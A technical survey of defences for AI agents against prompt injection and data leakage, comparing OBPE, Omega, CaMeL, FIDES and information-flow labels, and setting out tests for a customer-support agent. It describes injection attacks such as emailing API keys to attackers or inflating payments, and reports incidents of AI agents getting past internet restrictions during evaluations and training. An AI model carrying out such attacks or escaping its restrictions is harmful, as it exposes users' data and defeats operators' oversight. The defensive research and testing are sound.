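In August 2026, researchers at Redpanda, a data software company, tested a proxy that checks both tool calls and their results. They call the approach Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE) because the rules operate outside the model's reasoning. The owner of the data sets the most that agents may do with it. The team that runs an agent can add rules for that agent, but these can only narrow what the owner allows.

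Suppose the customer data team allows agents to read a customer's name, plan, charges and phone number, while the support team allows its agent only the name, plan and charges. The agent receives only the fields on both lists. If the support team later adds the date of birth to its list, the agent still won't receive it, so the customer data team doesn't have to review every support team rule to protect that field. Likewise, the smaller of the two teams' caps on records applies, and a refusal by either team overrides permission from the other. A rule can also hold a call until a person decides.

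Millstone and colleagues prove that an agent's rules cannot widen the owner's grant if, among other conditions, every call passes through the proxy and the agent cannot choose its own identity. OBPE does not secure messages between agents.

The tests used mock versions of Jira, which tracks work, and ServiceNow, which manages IT requests. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) each attempted 71 tasks three times, making 852 planned runs for each main set-up. One set-up gave the agent no data-handling rules, another put six such rules in its prompt, and a third kept those rules and added OBPE. The study had 3,621 runs in total, including smaller comparisons.

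| Share of runs | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt plus OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden action completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task completed, safely or not | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work completed safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

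The rules in the prompt made agents reveal less in their answers but barely changed what data they read. Having a second model review each answer did not help much either. In that comparison, which used only Claude Sonnet 4.6, 58.6 per cent of runs still had a security failure, because the review came after the data had reached the model.

The table counts every run equally, which gives more weight to scenarios with many similar tasks. With the 35 scenarios weighted equally, OBPE reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), compared with 57.4 points in the table. On 20 tasks, another model played an attacker that adapted to the agent's replies. It caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without OBPE and in 2 of 227 with it.

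Controlling calls and filtering whole records prevented failures in only 46.7 per cent of runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4 per cent, and hiding values and limiting what the agent could write raised it to 88.6 per cent. Using pattern matching to mask secrets in the remaining text raised it to 100 per cent on this benchmark, though the researchers don't claim that this method will find every secret.

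It is harder to judge how much OBPE hinders useful work. A language model graded the last two rows of the table, and no person checked its grades. OBPE was supposed to refuse or hold 12 of the 71 tasks, so part of the drop from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent was intended. On the 54 tasks where OBPE had to trim the request or the result, agents completed 71.7 per cent of runs. Only five tasks needed no intervention, too few to show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work. Most support tickets are ordinary, so the support team would have to measure this itself.

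In four of 1,065 runs with full OBPE, the agent still worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In another run, it searched on the hidden email field and reported how many records matched, which revealed part of the contents. The support agent's lookup tool should therefore let the model search only on fields it is allowed to read.

### Omega

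*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system for companies that do not want to trust their cloud provider. It runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the provider's software cannot read it. Agents have no network access of their own. To call a tool or message another agent, an agent sends a request to a component called the orchestrator, which checks it against a policy before carrying it out. A policy rule can restrict the server, the tool, the argument values and the number of calls, or require the user's permission.

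The researchers tested the policies with an adapted version of the MCPSecBench benchmark, using three servers with mock tools. For each of five kinds of attack, they combined 20 user requests with injected instructions and ran the set ten times with GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| Attack | Rule | Success without policy | Success with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a file of API keys to an attacker | Only listed recipients | 99.5% | 0% |
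| Buy an item twice | One purchase | 90% | 0% |
| Read a forbidden file | Only listed files | 100% | 0% |
| Call a tool that reveals credentials | No rule permits the tool | 99.5% | 0% |
| Increase the amount of a transfer | User must approve | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

In the transfer attack, the injected text adds $1,000 to the amount, so a $125 payment becomes $1,125. The policy stops this only if the user notices the difference.

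Blocking an attack did not always rescue the task. The researchers also measured how often the agent made the correct tool call:

| Model | No attack | Attack without policy | Attack with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The policy helped because a refused call returned an error, and the model could then try something else. The support agent's gateway should also return an error, but without details of the rule, because those could help an attacker look for gaps. The experiments tested the policy only during attacks, so the results don't show whether it would interfere with normal work.

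A policy check took 39.8 milliseconds on average, about 2.4 per cent of the 1.67 seconds a model request took. The double-charge ticket involves five calls to tools and other agents, including fetching the ticket and posting the reply, so checks at this speed would add about 0.2 seconds.

These results support the policy checks more than the rest of Omega. The prototype lacked the hardware separation between agents and the orchestrator that the design relies on, and the researchers only estimated the overhead of that separation. The attack tests covered tool calls but not messages between agents. They also left out attacks that change a tool's description, because Omega is supposed to detect altered tools by comparing them with a trusted registry.

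### Mistakes in the rules

In both studies, the same people wrote the rules and assembled the tests. Omega's zeros show that the rules fitted attacks the researchers anticipated, but a company has to write rules without knowing what an attacker will try. Neither study used real services. The OBPE mocks left out formatted text and complex nested records, which a result filter would have to handle in practice. Redpanda has a production version of OBPE, but the study reports no results from it.

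Even a correct rule can fail when another program applies it. In 116 of the main OBPE runs, the mock service mishandled the query that the proxy had made by combining the agent's search with the policy's limits. In 65 of those runs, the service searched more widely than it should have. Excluding all 116 barely changed the overall result, but a real database could make the same kind of error. The support agent's gateway therefore also counts the records returned, instead of relying only on the query it sent.

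A spelling mistake can also disable a rule. Omega's published rule against buying an item twice permits the tool `buy_item` but counts calls to `but_item`, so as printed, the count would stay at zero and the limit would never apply. The test results suggest that the researchers' working version had the right name. Default deny would not catch this, because the rule does permit the purchase. A policy checker could catch it by rejecting any tool name not in the registry.

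Software cannot detect when a valid rule grants more than the company intended. Analysis tools for Cedar can find rules that conflict or never take effect, but if the customer data team allows staff notes by mistake, OBPE will let them through. The team should read a sample of filtered records as well as the rules, because an unexpected staff note is easier to spot in a record than in a list of field names.

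## Make the policy depend on the data the agent has read

The support agent's rules stay the same throughout a session. The gateway lets the agent reply to a ticket when the session has read only the shop's opening hours, and also when it has just read a confidential page about fraud checks. A fixed rule can only allow both replies or block both. To allow the first and block the second, the gateway has to track what each session has read.

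### Data labels

Information-flow control, an established branch of computer security, attaches a label to each piece of data. It updates the labels when a program combines data and checks them before data leaves the system.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents with two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted, or as untrusted if an outsider could have written or altered it. When a program combines data *x* with data *y*, only people who may read both may read the result:

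readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A result based on *x* and *y* is trusted only if both are, and only people who may read both may read it. For example, customer C-1042 and the support staff may read her record, but only the staff may read the page about fraud checks, so only they may read text based on both.

The software then makes two checks before a tool call:

- Data may go to a destination only if everyone who can read it there is on the data's list of readers.
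- An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.

The readers check alone doesn't stop an injected instruction, but it limits where the agent can send data. The trust check alone would let confidential data out, but only from sessions that no outsider's text had influenced, so the release would probably be intentional.

### Session states for the support agent

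Suppose the operators also allow the gateway to contact the outside currency service that a few foreign refunds need. The gateway keeps one label per session and updates it whenever a tool result passes through. The operators set the label by source, so a ticket is always untrusted, and the permitted readers of a page from the document search come from that page's access list.

| What the session has read | Who may read text based on it | Trusted? | Currency service | Reply to the customer |
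|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and public help pages | Anyone | Yes | Open | No ticket yet |
| Also C-1042's ticket | C-1042 and staff | No | Closed | Open |
| Also C-1042's record | C-1042 and staff | No | Closed | Open |
| Also the page about fraud checks | Staff | No | Closed | Closed |

The agent loses outside access when the ticket arrives, because a stranger wrote the ticket and it contains a bank statement. The gateway has to tighten the label before it forwards the ticket to the harness. If the agent then requests an exchange rate, the gateway refuses, because a hijacked agent could put details from the statement in the request. The harness can avoid this by fetching the day's rates before the ticket.

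The gateway has to check every request, since a connection to the currency service may stay open after the label changes. It also has to start each ticket with a fresh label, which is safe only if the agent carries nothing over from earlier tickets. If the agent keeps notes between tickets, those notes need labels too.

The model endpoint is missing from the table because the agent needs it in every state. The company therefore has to assume that the model provider can see everything the agent reads, and keep any data the provider may not see out of the agent's reach.

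Under a strict trust check, the agent could never request a refund, since it always reads a stranger's ticket first. The operators can make an exception for refund requests because the billing agent checks the charge in its own records. Researchers call this kind of deliberate exception "endorsement" when it concerns trust and "declassification" when it concerns confidentiality.

### Why labels spread too far

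An ordinary program's code shows which inputs went into each result. A language model reads its whole message list at once, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced a given sentence. To be safe, the software has to give each output the combined label of everything on the list. If the support agent opens the staff-only page about fraud checks, finds nothing useful and then writes that the shop opens at nine, that reply is also labelled staff-only.

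Labels become more restrictive as a session goes on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end result, in which every piece of data is labelled "everything" and tracking labels is useless. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this "label creep" can make agents unusable without safe rules for relaxing labels.

Costa and colleagues measured how label checks affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with attacks planted in the data that tools return. When nobody was attacking it, an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 98.8 per cent of the banking tasks without label checks and 37.5 per cent with them.

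If one ticket in ten led the support agent to a staff-only page, 50 replies a day would need a colleague. Better labels can prevent some of these cases. The support team can label the refund rules public if it is happy for customers to read them, and keep the staff-only label for pages such as the one about fraud checks.

### CaMeL

Two designs from 2025 keep restricted data away from the model that chooses the actions. Both draw on Willison's 2023 proposal, in which a privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead.

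*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) acknowledges a gap in that proposal. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An instruction hidden in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then send the document to the attacker, even though it followed the correct plan.

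CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, closes this gap by tracking each value:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables that the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program needs something from free text, such as an address, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format.
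4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Anything derived from that value inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, the arguments and their labels. It can refuse to send the document if the address came from an untrusted file, or ask the user to confirm.

The design also improves privacy, because the privileged model's provider never receives the tool results. The quarantined model can be smaller, and a company could run it on its own machines.

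CaMeL doesn't fit the support agent neatly, because it trusts the request it plans from, and the support agent's requests come from strangers. The operators could instead write one plan for each kind of ticket and have the quarantined model pick one. A malicious ticket could then cause the wrong plan to run, but it couldn't add a step to any plan.

### CaMeL's results

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks. Other researchers have since run it with different models and got lower figures:

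- *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the paper's own system, completed 59.
- Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, ran the 97 tasks without attacks on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49.
- Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with two models. With its policies switched off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs on one model and 34 on the other. With them on, it completed 18 on each. It resisted every attack in the runs that finished.

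Some of this security comes from agents stopping before they leak anything, which also leaves the customer without an answer. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL stayed safe but didn't complete the task. In 4,706 of them, it made at most two tool calls and then stopped with a message. The MetaPermit tests used one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and another model might write better programs.

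These researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own systems, so they had little reason to tune it. Still, their results consistently show that attacks rarely succeed against CaMeL and that agents using it do worse on ordinary tasks. CaMeL's developers also concede that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users may stop reading approval requests if they get them constantly.

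### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time. When part of a tool's result would tighten the session's label, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still see the rest, so it may know when an email arrived without seeing its text.

The main model can pass a hidden variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of an outsider's influence, so a policy can let the main model read the answer and keep acting. A choice among eight kinds of ticket carries at most three bits. If the main model reads the whole variable, the session takes on the variable's label.

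In the support agent, the quarantined model could read the ticket and choose "double charge" from a list. The main model would then call the billing agent without having read the ticket, and the quarantined model would write the reply. An injected instruction could still alter the reply's wording.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

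| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In the attack tests without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the model from opening untrusted variables and continuing. With checks, none succeeded against either agent.

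Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, averaging 50 per cent against 42. The unprotected agent averaged 84 per cent. A better model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

The security results also depended on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. A company doesn't know which fields attackers will use, so it would have to either mark more fields, and have the agent complete fewer tasks, or risk missing one that attackers use.

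### What the labels miss

FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choices, such as making a call only for customers in debt. Costa and colleagues decided that preventing such inferences would be too restrictive, because the agent could do almost nothing visible after reading a secret.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL tightens a variable's label when the program changes the variable. If a secret determines whether the change happens, an unchanged variable also reveals something about the secret, but it is still labeled public. CaMeL also retries failed programs from outside the tracked interpreter, so an attacker who can observe many retries could recover a secret one bit at a time.

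Their remedy is a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every operation updates the labels. A computer-checked proof shows that secrets can influence public results only through explicit exceptions. The proof doesn't cover what an observer learns when a program fails to finish. Their banking agent completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, about as many as CaMeL without its policies.

Across three models, the agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. A label can mark the file as untrusted, but it can't establish whether the bill is genuine. The agent could pay only because its program was allowed to make an exception for the file. Without such exceptions, the attack failed, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

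CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, extends CaMeL. It checks the program before any tool runs and can enforce rules about order, such as "no refund before the customer lookup". It could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 benchmark policies this way. Most of the other six depend on facts available only while the program is running, such as who can read a file at that moment.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a version for several agents that sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached to the data. The support agent's requests to the billing agent need to be sent the same way, or the billing agent might take a stranger's words as the company's instructions.

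Planning everything in advance gets harder as tasks become more open-ended. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a whole computer. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

### Contextual integrity as a network check

A label that lists permitted readers doesn't record why someone is sending the data. Nissenbaum's contextual integrity accounts for the reason, because one of its five elements is the terms on which the sender shares the data. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) explains that a flow is proper only when all five elements fit the norms of the setting. For example, Tran and colleagues note that medical information is appropriate in a health application but not at a restaurant-booking service.

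Tran and colleagues propose turning such norms into a function, `check_flow(sender, recipient, task, labels)`, that the network runs each time data moves from one service to another. The support agent's gateway could obtain all the values it needs without relying on the model:

| Element | Value for the double-charge reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Support agent | Workload identity |
| Recipient | Customer C-1042 | Ticket service's record of who opened the ticket |
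| Subject | Customer C-1042 | Label on the customer record |
| Type of information | September charges | Label on the field |
| Terms | Resolving the customer's own ticket | Ticket's token |

If the customer asks the agent to send the charges to her accountant, only the recipient changes, and the norm might allow it with her consent. The gateway would need proof of that consent from the ticket service, because a prompt injection could make the agent falsely report it.

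Writing the norms is harder than checking them. *Privacy Conductor* describes earlier work that translated legislation into formal logic, and later studies that surveyed people about what they consider appropriate. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance, because an agent can turn one instruction into actions across many services. The support agent has a narrow job, so its operators could probably cover most tickets with a dozen norms, but a general office assistant would need far more.

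A field's label also becomes inexact once the model puts the field into a sentence. The gateway can then determine that the session read the September charges, but not whether the reply mentions them.

### Fixed rules or a second model

A second language model, called a judge, can read the agent's reply and decide whether it is proper. The case for using a judge is strongest when the harm lies in what the text means. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes three kinds of leak: an agent may share more detail than the task needs, reach too wide an audience, such as through a calendar entry, or leave out a fact but give enough context for the reader to work it out. A fixed rule is unlikely to catch, for example, a message that omits an employee's illness but mentions her weekly hospital appointments.

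In PrivacyFlow, the agent checks its own planned flows, so an injection that takes over the agent may also control the result of the check. Tran and colleagues put the judge outside the agent, but it still reads text that an attacker may have influenced. The gateway can reduce this risk by giving the judge the gateway's own labels and records instead of the agent's description of the task, and by accepting only fixed answers such as "allow" or "refuse".

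The case for fixed rules is that they are predictable. The same request in the same state gets the same answer, so operators can test the rules, and an attacker can't get a different answer through persuasion. An attacker may get past a judge after enough attempts, as with the injection filters that Willison distrusts. But fixed rules also made mistakes in the AgentDojo tests, where they blocked much legitimate work, and only a ban on exceptions stopped the false bill.

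Nobody has published error rates for a judge like the one Tran and colleagues propose. If it refused 2 per cent of proper replies and missed 5 per cent of leaks, it would wrongly stop about ten replies a day out of 500. If one reply in 1,000 contained a leak, the judge would catch one about every two days, and only about one in 22 refusals would be justified.

A judge is also slower than fixed checks. At the speeds Bodea and colleagues measured for Omega, judging all five calls to tools and other agents for the double-charge ticket would add about eight seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for fixed checks. Judging only the final reply would add less than two seconds, which hardly matters to a customer waiting for an answer.

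*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) combines the two approaches. Ordinary code tracks which records the agent has read, and a judge compares the outgoing text with those records. This helps the judge spot a paraphrase or coded reference that would look harmless on its own.

The support agent's operators could add such a judge after the fixed rules and allow it only to refuse replies. If an injection fooled the judge, the fixed rules would still apply, and the company would be no worse off than without the judge.

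Until the company has measured how often the judge is wrong, an employee should review the 50 replies blocked each day because the agent had read a staff-only page. The judge could check these replies and release those that contain nothing from the page, but every leak it missed would then reach a customer. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on model decisions to relax labels can weaken the guarantees.

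## Test whether the policy holds

The support agent can answer tickets normally while part of its policy is missing. Nobody reports the problem, because a missing rule becomes apparent only when the agent tries something it should not be able to do.

Two AI companies found gaps of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations from evaluations that should have had no internet access. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In both cases a configuration error left a way around the company's intended restrictions, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after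 security overhaul* (2026) reports for OpenAI. Anthropic concluded that validating every internet path before the evaluations began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The support agent's operators should likewise check its isolation before launch and after every change.

### Set up the tests

The testers run a copy of the support agent in a test namespace, with the same container images, labels, service account and gateway rules. Its database holds only invented customers, and it uses a test account at the ticket service. The testers set up their own outside server and domain to stand in for an attacker's. They test only systems that the company owns or has permission to test.

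Each test has to run from inside the workload, because a request from a laptop or an unlabelled pod would test different rules. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, a pod started by hand may have a hole that the real agent doesn't, because Amazon's plugin doesn't apply network policies to standalone pods.

A failed connection doesn't prove that the policy blocked it, because the target may have been down or the tester may have mistyped its name. Shortly before testing each forbidden connection, testers should make the same request from a pod without the policy and confirm that it succeeds. They should also check that each test produces the expected log entry. Standard Kubernetes network policies don't log blocked connections, so testers need a network plugin that does, such as Cilium.

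An error message can also count as a pass. Red Hat sent made-up credentials to a login service behind its new policies and got back the code for a failed login. This was the right result, because the service could reject the credentials only if the request had reached it.

Red Hat's published test run had nine checks, which confirmed that pods kept running, web pages responded, a name lookup worked and the logs showed no new errors. None of them tried a connection that the policies should have blocked, so all nine would have passed even if the policies had blocked nothing.

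Hostile tickets alone test the policy poorly, because if the model ignores the injected text, the agent never makes the forbidden call and the policy has nothing to block. Testers also need a script that runs in the agent's pod with the agent's credentials, which can make the call every time. Hostile tickets still test the model and the policy together, and the gateway's log shows which of the two stopped an attack.

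### Connections that must succeed

In these tests, D-1 is an invented customer with a duplicate charge and an open ticket.

| Test from the agent's pod | Expected result | Expected log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the gateway's name | An address inside the cluster | DNS proxy: allowed query from the agent's pod |
| Send the model a short prompt | A reply | Gateway: model endpoint, company's own account |
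| Look up D-1 with D-1's ticket | One record, without date of birth or staff notes | Gateway: ticket, tool, customer, removed fields |
| Search for the refund rules | The support team's page | Gateway and document search: the same search |
| Request a refund of the duplicate charge | Status, amount and reference | Gateway and billing agent: the same ticket number |
| Post a reply to D-1's ticket | The reply appears in the test account | Gateway: method, path and bytes sent |
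| Ask the cloud provider which role the agent holds | The agent's own role | Cloud audit log: the same role |

Checking which role the agent is using shows whether it has fallen back on the machine's credentials. The other tests would not detect this fault.

### Connections that must fail

D-2 is another invented customer, with a separate ticket.

| Test | Expected result | Expected log entry |
|---|---|---|
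| A script ignores the proxy setting and contacts the testers' server, over IPv4 and then IPv6 | Both attempts time out | Network plugin: two drops. Testers' server: nothing |
| The script sends the same request through the gateway | Gateway refuses | Gateway: host not on the allowlist |
| The agent's pod looks up a name in the testers' domain | DNS proxy refuses | DNS proxy: refused query. Testers' name server: nothing |
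| The pod contacts the metadata service, unless its own identity comes from there | Times out | Network plugin: drop |
| The pod contacts the Kubernetes API, the customer database and the billing agent directly | All three time out | Network plugin: three drops |
| The agent asks for D-2's record with D-1's ticket | Gateway refuses | Gateway: customer doesn't match ticket |
| The agent calls the document server's sharing tool | Gateway refuses | Gateway: tool not permitted |
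| The agent posts to D-2's ticket while handling D-1's | Gateway refuses | Gateway: path not permitted |
| The agent replies to D-1 after reading the page about fraud checks | Gateway refuses | Gateway: session is staff-only |
| The container for generated scripts opens any connection | Fails | Network plugin: drop from that container's pod |

Testing the script container can reveal that operators have put it in the same Kubernetes pod as the harness, which is a common mistake. Containers in a pod share a network, so scripts there can reach everything the harness can. The script container needs its own pod.

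The gateway is the first component to reject several of these requests, so the tests don't show whether anything behind it would have rejected them too. Podala Narasimha proposes testing each enforcement point by disabling the layers above it. In the test cluster, the operators can switch off the gateway's customer check and request D-2's record again. The lookup service should reject the request. They can then let a test pod reach the billing agent directly, and the billing agent should reject its request because it carries no ticket token. With the kernel's policy removed, the cloud firewall should still drop a script's connection to the testers' server. If any of these requests succeeds, the company has only one working control against it, not the two it expected.

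### Mark dummy records to reveal leaks

The tests so far check for forbidden connections, but data can also leave through permitted ones. To detect this, the testers fill the copied database with perhaps 200 invented customers and give each record unique marks. Useful marks are an account number in the company's real format, an email address in the testers' domain and an odd but harmless detail, such as a delivery note about a blue gate. The records should look ordinary, since a model might treat a customer called "LEAK TEST 001" differently from a genuine one.

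After each run, the testers search for the marks everywhere data could end up: the ticket service's history, the outside server, the DNS logs, the billing agent's messages, the document search's requests and the company's own log stores. D-1's details are allowed in D-1's ticket, the refund request and requests to the model, but anywhere else they are a leak. The gateway's ordinary log should contain only the customer number, because the operators configured the gateway not to record request bodies.

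An exact search misses an account number that the model has spelt out in words. The testers can also search for common encodings, and someone should read a sample of replies for the harmless details. At a minute each, 100 replies take less than two hours. The testers should also send one marked record to their own server and confirm that the search finds it. Otherwise, a clean result may only mean that the search doesn't work.

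### Stop the policy service

The support agent's gateway should fail closed. Operators can test this by deliberately causing failures in the test namespace while a script keeps trying forbidden connections.

| Fault | Expected result | Expected log entry |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway stops | Tickets wait; direct connections still time out | Harness: connection errors. Network plugin: drops |
| The program that evaluates the gateway's rules stops | Gateway refuses every call | Gateway: no decision available |
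| That program answers ten seconds late | Gateway refuses at its deadline and ignores the late answer | Gateway: deadline passed |
| The token service stops | New tickets wait; the agent doesn't fall back on the machine's role | Gateway: missing ticket token |
| The network plugin's program stops on one machine | Rules already loaded keep blocking; name lookups may fail | Cluster: plugin unavailable. Testers' server: nothing |

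Slow responses need their own test because software often handles a late answer differently from a missing one. Gopalakrishna made it a design requirement for Connection Escrow that nobody could open a connection by delaying the verifier.

### Restart and scale the agent

Restarting the agent can expose a missing rule for something it needs only at start-up. The support agent, for example, has to obtain fresh cloud credentials when it restarts. Red Hat restarts critical pods during its tests for the same reason and checks that they recover. Its password store, for instance, has to rejoin its cluster.

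The opposite fault occurs when a pod starts before its policy applies. To check for this, the testers make the container's first command contact their outside server ten times a second for a minute. They then increase the agent from one copy to ten, so that Kubernetes places pods on machines that haven't run the agent before. The server should receive no requests from any pod. If it receives requests during a pod's first two seconds, the operators need to delay the harness until the policy is in place.

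Restarting the gateway can cause a less obvious leak. If the gateway restarts after the agent has read the page about fraud checks and loses the session's staff-only label, it may treat the session as new and allow the reply. The testers should restart the gateway after the agent reads the page but before it replies, and check that the gateway refuses the reply.

If two copies of the gateway each keep their own count, the daily caps double, from 5 MB of replies to 10 MB and from 750 customer lookups to 1,500. To test for this, a script makes 751 lookups spread over both copies, and the last one should fail.

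### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the testers send the agent 300 hostile tickets and find no leaked marks. If attacks like these succeed with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials produce no leaks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1 per cent and *n* = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A true rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore produce at least one leak in at least about 95 per cent of such tests, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. When a test finds no leaks, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

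| Clean trials | Highest leak rate consistent with them (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The agent would still be unsafe at the limit. If five of its 500 daily tickets were hostile and 1 per cent of those succeeded, a customer's data would leak about once every 20 days.

The calculation also fails if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the 300 tickets contain only ten different injected texts, each used 30 times, and the agent reacts to a given text the same way every time. The testers then have only ten trials, and the limit rises to about 26 per cent. Omega stopped every attempt at four kinds of attack in 200 runs each, which would put the limit at 1.5 per cent if the runs were independent. But the 200 runs were 20 requests repeated ten times, so if the repeats behaved alike, the limit would be about 14 per cent.

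One leak in 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the leak rate to about 1.6 per cent. The testers should find and repair the cause rather than accept that limit. They then need 300 new trials, because the old ones tested the system before the repair.

Running many trials is useful for testing a model, whose behaviour varies from run to run, but adds little for a firewall rule, which gives the same result each time. After a few blocked attempts at one address, testers learn more by trying a different port, pod or machine than by repeating the attempt 300 times.

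### Attackers who adapt

Three hundred clean trials are evidence that the policy holds against attacks similar to those tested. An attacker looks for an attack that works and then reuses it, rather than drawing one at random from the testers' collection.

Even after 300 trials without a leak, about 1 per cent of all possible injected texts could still get data out. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 different texts chosen at random would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who learned from each refusal would do better. Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement used an adaptive attacker and reported 2 failures in 227 runs. Even if those runs were a random sample, the true failure rate could be nearly 3 per cent. A human expert might also find attacks that the model playing the attacker missed.

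The support team should also give a few skilled testers several days to try to get a marked record out. The testers should be able to read the policy and see why each attempt failed, since a real attacker may work out much of this over time. The result measures effort, such as "two testers, three days, first leak after nine hours", and should not be reported as a leak rate. If the testers find no leak, the company has learned that a leak is hard for those people in that time.

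OpenAI similarly tested its defences with its own agents. After strengthening those defences in September, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. In a separate review earlier that year, the AI evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the groups it had since patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Someone other than the person who repaired the support agent's policy should confirm that the repair works.

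### Count completed tickets and measure delay

Testers have to measure both how many attacks the policy stops and how many ordinary tasks the agent can still finish, because a policy that blocked everything would pass every leak test. CaMeL and FIDES stopped nearly all attacks but left many ordinary tasks unfinished.

The team can take 200 old tickets, replace the customers' details with invented ones and run each ticket with and without the policy. Suppose the agent completes 184 without it and 178 with it, and that eight tickets fail only with the policy and two fail only without it. Because the model can act differently on each run, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time even if the policy had no effect. The team should look up the eight tickets in the gateway's log. A ticket with a refusal in its log probably needs a narrower rule or a better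 tool. A ticket without a refusal probably failed for some other reason.

Podala Narasimha suggests running such a comparison with no controls, with instructions to the model only, with each layer alone and with all layers together. This would show the support team which layer reduces the number of completed tickets most. He would also count the approvals each incident needs and measure how long people take to give them, since colleagues who start approving in two seconds have probably stopped reading.

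Delay should be small on average. At the speeds reported for Omega, six model requests take about 10 seconds, and the policy checks on a ticket add about 0.2 seconds. Maiti reports that gVisor, a sandbox with its own kernel layer, adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while a model's reply takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. The sandbox also slows sequential file reads by 20 to 40 per cent, which would matter more for a script that reads large attachments.

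The testers should record the times of the slowest 5 per cent of tickets as well as the median, because the median may not show a serious delay. If one policy check in 50 hung for ten seconds and each ticket needed five checks, nearly one ticket in ten would be delayed by at least ten seconds, but the median ticket would be no slower.

### Nine healthcare agents

Companies rarely publish results from agents in production. One exception is Maiti's *Caging the Agents* (March 2026), which describes four layers of defence for nine agents at a healthcare technology company: sandboxes, credential proxies, network allowlists and prompt rules that mark outside text as untrusted.

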